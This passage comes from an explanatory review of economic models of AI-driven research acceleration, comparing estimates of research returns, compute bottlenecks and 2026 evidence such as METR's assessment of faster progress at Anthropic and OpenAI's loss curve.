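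For growth to last, the share of research tasks that need people also has to keep shrinking towards zero. If 1 per cent of tasks always needed people, research effort could rise at most 10,000-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, or about 720-fold at 0.3. Growth would eventually fade, but only after far more research than people could have done alone.

### Automation without enough AI labour

With a fixed number of computers, automating more tasks spreads the same AI labour more thinly. The next table shows research effort as a multiple of what people achieve alone, for an elasticity of 0.5. AI labour is measured in human researchers.

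| Share of tasks that AI can do | 9 AI researchers per person | 99 per person | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 55 | 100 |
| 99% | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

In the first row, the human tasks limit research, so even unlimited AI labour hardly helps. In the first column, AI labour becomes the limit. Nine AI researchers and one person can do at most ten people's work, so AI that can do 99 per cent of tasks achieves no more than AI that can do 90 per cent.

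With fixed compute, AI labour can grow only if AI becomes more efficient. Tadepalli's model therefore has two conditions for an explosion, one for the spread of automation and one for efficiency, and both must be met. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. AI companies also use a large part of their compute to test new methods, and even a huge AI workforce might have to wait for the results. How much this would slow research depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. A careful researcher might learn as much from a few small tests as a careless one does from many large tests, but some ideas may work only at full scale.

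Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure this elasticity. They suppose that AI can fully replace human researchers while the amount of compute stays fixed. In the notation used here, their conditions for an explosion are

- r > 1 if the elasticity between compute and research labour is above one
- r × (1−γ) > 1 if it is exactly one, where γ is the weight of compute
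- β < 0 if it is below one

The last condition is very hard to meet, because ideas would have to get easier to find, and growth would then explode even without AI.

Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. If a 1 per cent fall in the price of compute relative to salaries leads companies to use 2 per cent more compute per employee, the elasticity is 2. Their estimate is 2.58, which would make compute and labour good substitutes.

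The result reverses when they measure compute differently. As AI models grow, a test at realistic scale requires more compute, so the useful quantity may be the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. To measure this, they divide research compute by training compute. The estimated elasticity then falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra research labour is useless without more experiments.

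The table shows how much the choice matters if compute is fixed, compute and labour start with equal weights, and AI labour rises a thousandfold.

| How Whitfill and Wu measure compute | Elasticity | Increase in research effort | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research compute | 2.58 | 330-fold | None |
| The same, only data since 2020 | 1.49 | 160-fold | None |
| The same, with adjusted compute prices | 0.89 | 16-fold | 325-fold |
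| Number of near-frontier experiments | About 0 | None | No increase |

Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity of 0.89 is below the threshold of one, which rules out an explosion under their own conditions. The threshold can also mislead, because the same elasticity still allows a 16-fold increase in research effort, which could speed up AI progress enormously for a while.

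Neither main estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu have only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They had no direct data on how much compute the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second version, because it makes the number of frontier experiments constant. But if the first version were right, adding training compute to the calculation should not have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely.

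*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still describes the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed. Better estimates would need records of what companies spend on experiments, and tests of how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If AI became better than people at making such predictions, each unit of compute would yield more useful experiments, and compute would limit progress less.

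If experiments are the bottleneck, the compute available for them limits growth. In the earlier example, where compute grows by 10 per cent a year and r is 0.8, efficiency grows by 40 per cent a year if experiments don't limit research. If they do, additional AI researchers don't help, and efficiency grows by only 8 per cent. If each experiment also has to grow with the largest models, even this slower growth requires research compute to rise faster than training compute, because otherwise the number of experiments stays the same and growth fades.

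### A small share of work can still set the pace

People's share of tasks is thus a poor guide to how much growth depends on their work. In the first example, where human tasks have a weight of 0.1, a 1 per cent increase in human input initially raises research effort by 0.1 per cent. After machine input has risen a hundredfold, the same increase raises it by 0.92 per cent, even though the division of tasks hasn't changed.

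The model by Gersbach and colleagues excludes this possibility, because workers, AI and blueprints are perfect substitutes in production. Suppose production needed all three instead, with an elasticity of 0.5 and

effective input = 1/(1/l + 1/(φA·A) + 1/(φR·R))

where, as before, l is the number of production workers, A is the level of AI, R is the stock of blueprints, and φA and φR convert AI and blueprints into workers. Effective input could then never exceed l, however good AI became. The contribution of production workers shrinks to nothing in the original model, but here it would set the limit on output.

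With this change, the paper's central result would also no longer hold. As blueprints accumulated, each new one would add less to output, while an extra production worker would remain valuable. Pay in applied research would eventually fall below pay in production, and skilled people would leave research. AI would stop improving one period after people stopped making blueprints.

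## How strong the feedback is by current estimates

Whether growth fades or explodes in these models depends mainly on the returns to research (r) and the share of research that AI does. Economists have decades of data on computer chips and the economy as a whole, but only a few years of data on AI software, which matters most for self-improvement. Staff, computing power and spending all grew very fast in those years.

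### Measuring the returns to research

On a balanced growth path, technology grows r times as fast as research input, so

r = growth of technology / growth of research input

Bloom and colleagues found that the number of chip researchers rose eighteenfold over some four decades, or about 7 per cent a year. Chip density grew by 35 per cent a year, so r, the ratio of the second growth rate to the first, is about 5. In the whole US economy, research input grew about three times as fast as productivity, which gives an r of 0.32. Davidson and colleagues use values of 5 for hardware, 0.32 for the whole economy and about 1 for AI software.

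The hardware figure probably overstates the returns to future hardware research. Chip density has one of the steadiest records of improvement of any technology, and it may become harder to raise as transistors approach physical limits. The calculation also attributes to chip researchers all the gains that came from optics, chemistry and materials science. Density is also only a proxy for computing power per dollar, which is what the model requires.

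### Why software is the hardest case

Researchers infer gains in algorithmic efficiency from how much less compute a new model needs to match an old one, because they can't count efficiency directly as they can count the transistors on a chip. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

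Other estimates vary widely. Some cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Others also include later stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Each estimate in the next table is a growth rate listed by Cunningham and colleagues, divided by the growth rate they assume for research input, a tripling every year.

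| What the estimate covers | Efficiency growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, the value they use | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

(The division uses logarithms, because these rates are too large for simple percentages.)

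Research input is also hard to measure. Estimates of staff growth at the leading companies range from twofold to threefold a year, and if total input only doubled each year, the middle row would give an r of 1.6 instead of 1. AI companies don't publish how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI. But OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Research input may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower r unless efficiency growth has sped up too.

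Staff and compute grew at similar rates, so the data also can't show which of them produced the progress. An r of 1 is the return to increasing both researchers and the compute for their experiments. AI that replaces researchers adds research labour but not compute, so its return would be lower if experiments are a bottleneck.

A further difficulty is that some algorithms pay off only in large models. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case:

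capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only as long as A is smaller than T. Once A has caught up, further algorithms are useless until somebody builds a bigger computer, and with fixed compute capability never exceeds T². In such a world, past growth in efficiency would say little about what AI researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of machines.

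Davidson addresses this problem in a separate blog post, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), and concludes that it probably makes little difference. The distortion depends on how much compute grows between two measurements, and Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it grows by less than half in three months, so little of the gain measured in that time could depend on larger scale. If the guess is right, the companies' internal figures should be distorted little, but outsiders who compare models released years apart still have the problem.

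### How much automation an explosion would take

Given values for r, the explosion condition is that AI's share of production tasks, plus r times AI's share of research tasks for each research field, exceeds 1. The third column gives the thresholds that Davidson and colleagues report when AI performs the same share f of tasks in all the sectors concerned. The last column repeats the calculation assuming a weaker record of progress in hardware.

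| Where AI does a share f of the tasks | Condition | Threshold | Threshold if r for hardware were 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | f > 1 | about 100% | about 100% |
| Hardware research | 5f > 1 | 20% | 50% |
| Software and hardware research | 6f > 1 | 17% | 33% |
| All research and production | 7.5f > 1 | 13% | 22% |

In the last row, software contributes 1, hardware 5 and production 1. General research adds about 0.5 rather than 0.32 if ordinary machines supply a third of the inputs to production.

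Hardware accounts for two thirds of the total, so the low thresholds depend mainly on the record of a single industry. The threshold for software alone is also fragile, because it equals 1/r and the available estimates of r include both 0.8 and 2.1. At 0.8, even complete automation would not be enough, while at 2.1, AI would need to do just under half of the research.

The economy has probably not yet reached the 13 per cent threshold. In a model where the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, AI's share of the tasks equals its share of the spending on them. To reach the threshold, AI would therefore have to account for 13 per cent of what firms pay for work that people or AI could do, and 13 per cent of research budgets. Spending on all information-processing equipment is still below 2 per cent of American output. AI's share of research budgets at chip and AI companies may be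 much higher, but no public figures exist. The thresholds assume an elasticity of one, and would be higher if some human tasks are hard to replace.

### Six years to a singularity

Davidson and colleagues also simulate their economy, and technology becomes infinite after about six years. This timing can't be calculated from the thresholds alone, because it depends on how far automation exceeds them, how fast technology is growing at the start, and the individual values of λ and β rather than their ratio.

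A simplified version of the hardware loop shows how much the first of these matters. In this version, chips improve by 35 per cent a year at first, λ = 1, β = 0.2, the number of human researchers is constant, and firms have a steady budget for computers, which they replace at once. If AI does 25 per cent of hardware research, just above the threshold, the equations reach infinity after 57 years, and the growth rate rises only from 35 to 42 per cent in the first decade. If AI does half the research, they reach infinity in less than ten years, and if it does all of it, in less than four.

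The six-year figure depends on several assumptions that make growth faster: that AI labour can make up for scarce human work, that returns to research stay the same at every level of technology, and that each improvement speeds up research immediately. The last assumption is especially doubtful for hardware, since companies need years to build a chip factory. The simulation shows that an explosion could be quick if feedback is strong and nothing slows it, but it gives no reason to expect a singularity six years after any particular level of automation.

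### What one more point of capability has to achieve

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the current strength of the feedback. Their calibration covers only the software loop, because they expect loops that run through the economy to be slower. They ask how much more research gets done when AI becomes a little more capable, so they don't need to decide which research tasks AI has automated.

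To measure capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with which the research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one scale. A point is a small step: Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. In simplified notation, their condition for an acceleration that sustains itself is

r × u × s > 1

Here u is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point of capability, and s is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7, or by 1 on a natural logarithmic scale.

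They set r to 1. They estimate s from the relationship between training compute and the ECI in existing models, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. This gives s = 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The condition then becomes u > 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

One trip around the loop shows why. Suppose AI gains one point and this raises research effort by 15 per cent. With r = 1, efficiency eventually rises by 15 per cent as well, which adds 0.15 × 6.5, or about one point, roughly matching the initial gain. With a smaller u, progress fades unless people or compute are added.

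The choice of scale doesn't affect this result, because if a point were twice as large, u would double and s would halve. But the threshold does depend on r. It falls to 7 per cent if r is 2.1 and rises to 18 per cent if r is 0.8.

### Where the 9 per cent comes from

Cunningham and colleagues have "almost no evidence" for u, the hardest number to find. They estimate it roughly from the period when programmers began using coding agents. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, together with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point.

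At 9 per cent, the strength of the loop is about 0.56, so each point of capability leads to a little more than half a point of further progress. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and less generous assumptions reduce the estimate considerably:

| Gain in research effort over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop |
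|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 9% | 0.56 |
| Twofold, upper end of a METR survey of technical workers | 4% | 0.28 |
| 1.4-fold, lower end of that survey | 2% | 0.14 |
| Fourfold for labour only, if labour is a third of research input | 3% | 0.19 |

The last row matters because engineers who work four times as fast still share the same computers. The calculation also mixes figures for two models, since the fourfold figure comes from a report on Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

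A second way to estimate u uses older studies of the trade-off between training a model and running it. According to these studies, one more ECI point is equivalent to running about 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. The overall gain depends on AI's share of research spending. For u to reach 15 per cent, running AI would have to take up at least half of the research budget, and at the lower end of the range even the whole budget would barely be enough. Cunningham and colleagues think the actual share is still low compared with the shares spent on people and experiments. So either the fourfold figure is much too high, or the older studies understate what today's more capable models add.

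These figures are averages over 16 points, while the condition concerns the next point. Suppose the first ten points made research 1.4 times as productive and the last six raised this to four times. The average gain would still be 9 per cent per point, but the last six points would have added about 17 per cent each, which is above the threshold. Two changes give some evidence that the gain per point is rising. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although lines of code are a poor measure of research. It also compared people and AI on decisions about what to do next in AI research, and Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for models from 2025.

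Overall growth can also be explosive when the software loop is below the threshold. If the loop's strength is 0.56 and hardware has an r of 5, AI would need to do only about 9 per cent of hardware research to bring the sum to 1. The September estimate therefore doesn't contradict Davidson and colleagues, who also find that software alone needs almost complete automation.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

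AI could pass the threshold and still change little outside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. Algorithm improvements can be clearly scored, and AI learns tasks with clear scores more easily than work that takes judgement or months to assess.

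Suppose the loop is strong enough that the growth rate of efficiency rises in proportion to A^0.2. If the effect of each further gain in efficiency on broad capabilities shrinks in proportion to A^(−0.3), the growth rate of broad capabilities is proportional to A^(−0.1), so it falls even as algorithms improve faster. The result might be many mathematical proofs and better code but slow progress in most other work.

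So far, the wider economy shows little sign of the capabilities measured in AI tests. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. Firms take time to adopt new tools, so the survey can't show whether AI lacks these capabilities or firms have yet to use them.

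Progress can stall in the same way inside AI research. If a model's total compute is the sum of what two algorithms use, and AI can improve only one of them, the other soon accounts for nearly all of the total. When the two start out using equal amounts, a tenfold improvement in one makes the whole 1.8 times as efficient, and an infinite improvement only doubles its efficiency. Some algorithms can also improve only up to a limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. Such limits would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

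### Faster progress at Anthropic

In November 2026, two months after this estimate, METR published much better evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses internal data, including data on unreleased models. The team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examined staffing and compute figures, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

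METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies.

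These results are mostly evidence about u, and they fit the September estimate surprisingly well. Since a loop of strength k multiplies growth by 1/(1−k), a strength of 0.5 doubles the long-run pace of progress if people and compute keep growing as before. In the equation, a strength of 0.5 requires a u of about 8 per cent. METR's wider range for the speed-up, from 1.3 to 3, corresponds to strengths between 0.23 and 0.67 if AI caused all of the speed-up. Growth takes time to adjust, so a loop that has recently become stronger may not have had its full effect yet.

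A loop well below the threshold would thus produce a doubled pace. A loop above the threshold would also pass through a doubled pace as growth accelerated, so the speed-up alone can't distinguish the two. They could be told apart only if the other inputs stopped growing. In an economy that had settled at the doubled pace, with k = 0.5 and λ = β = 1, efficiency growth would then fall by almost two thirds within a year. Above the threshold, it would keep rising even without growth in the other inputs.

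The size of the speed-up also suggests that some of Anthropic's faster progress on the index may come from training that improves test scores more than it improves efficiency in general. If efficiency used to triple every year while training compute grew 4.5-fold, efficiency would have to improve about 40-fold a year for the index to rise twice as fast with the same growth in compute. That is far above every estimate in the first table. The speed-up of 1.4 for all companies requires only about 8.5-fold, which is within the table's range.

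In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, the critic nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Coding agents were too weak then to explain that speed-up. Anthropic's models show a similar break only in late 2025, possibly because Anthropic adopted the same change in training later. Epoch AI also dates an acceleration of about 90 per cent in the best ECI scores to April 2024, and links it to reasoning models.

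If this explanation is right, the speed-up is weak evidence about u. METR had access to evidence that might rule the explanation out, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check. METR thought other causes had contributed in late 2025.

Davidson uses a similar breakdown of the loop in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Davidson now sees the link from more capable AI to more research labour as much stronger than before, but the link from labour to total research effort as only slightly stronger, because compute could still become a bottleneck at several times today's pace. Davidson argues that anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should instead raise their estimate of r, since something must have made research more productive. That holds if the returns to research have improved lastingly, but a single new training method could also raise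 the pace for a year or two without changing r.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the same findings as a sign that, on a simple extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. The findings support earlier dates for the automation of AI research, but whether progress then sustains itself depends on r.

### OpenAI's loss curve

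OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for tracking models' loss after pretraining, which measures how well they predict text (lower is better). On a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to a summary by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

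*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the recent pace, OpenAI would get from a loss of 0.76 to the range OpenAI describes in about five or six months.

This evidence reflects growth in both efficiency and compute, since both lower the loss, and it can't show how much AI contributed. A comment by gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that involves no feedback. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused compute at once. The numbers are compatible with this, since loss fell by about 0.06 a year on average from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the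 0.76 model in 2026, less than half the recent pace. If gw is right, part of the sevenfold acceleration is temporary catch-up.

The measurement has weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how its models split text into units between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the comparison. The data also show almost no improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable over those three years.

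*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, notes that most of that progress came from later stages of training, which loss doesn't capture. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) finds that among downloadable models with the same loss, ECI scores still rise about half as fast as the best scores overall.

The two measures have also diverged in the other direction. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss data break with their earlier trend while the ECI does not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. For the September condition, the divergence raises doubt about whether s is roughly constant, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. If better pretraining now adds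 fewer points to the index than it used to, s has fallen and the threshold for u is above 15 per cent. If the index has become too crude to detect the improvement, s may not have changed at all.

Faster efficiency gains would raise r only if research input had not sped up as much. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the compute share for AI coding suggests that research input may have sped up at least as much. The loss curve is good evidence that pretraining has improved quickly in 2026, but it is no reason to raise or lower the September estimate of the feedback.

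### What AI researchers can do alone

Cunningham and colleagues summarise tests in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on research problems without human help. The models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but solved few complex debugging problems. The results are difficult to place on a common scale. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Trehan and Chopra, who found weaknesses both in AI's research judgement and in how it carries out its ideas.

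This evidence concerns the share of research tasks that AI can do. The mixed results suggest that the share was large for optimization but well below 100 per cent overall. The results can't measure u, and AI may greatly speed up researchers even if it can't replace them. But they suggest that these models could not yet run the software loop without people.

AI is improving quickly on tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of tasks AI can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with 131 days (about 4.3 months) in the estimate Tadepalli used. The human share of AI research may therefore be shrinking faster than Tadepalli calculated. Rapid progress on checkable tasks, combined with the weaknesses in judgement that Trehan and Chopra found, is roughly what a narrow acceleration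 would produce.

### Measuring progress with fixed inputs

The theory is about what would happen to progress if the number of people, the stock of compute and the level of spending stayed the same, but all the evidence from 2026 comes from companies where these were growing. No company is likely to freeze its budget for an experiment, so economists have to estimate what each input contributed and subtract it. To help with these estimates, Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how much compute they use to train each model and how they divide their research budgets. They also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

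Companies could measure u more directly by giving randomly chosen research teams a better model than others and comparing their output. For two models one ECI point apart, the threshold corresponds to a difference of only 15 per cent. If the output of similar teams typically varies by about 50 per cent, a reliable test would need about 165 teams in each group, more than most companies have. With models five points apart, seven teams in each group would be enough to detect an effect of the same size per point. But this test would again measure an average of u across the gap, which could hide a recent rise.
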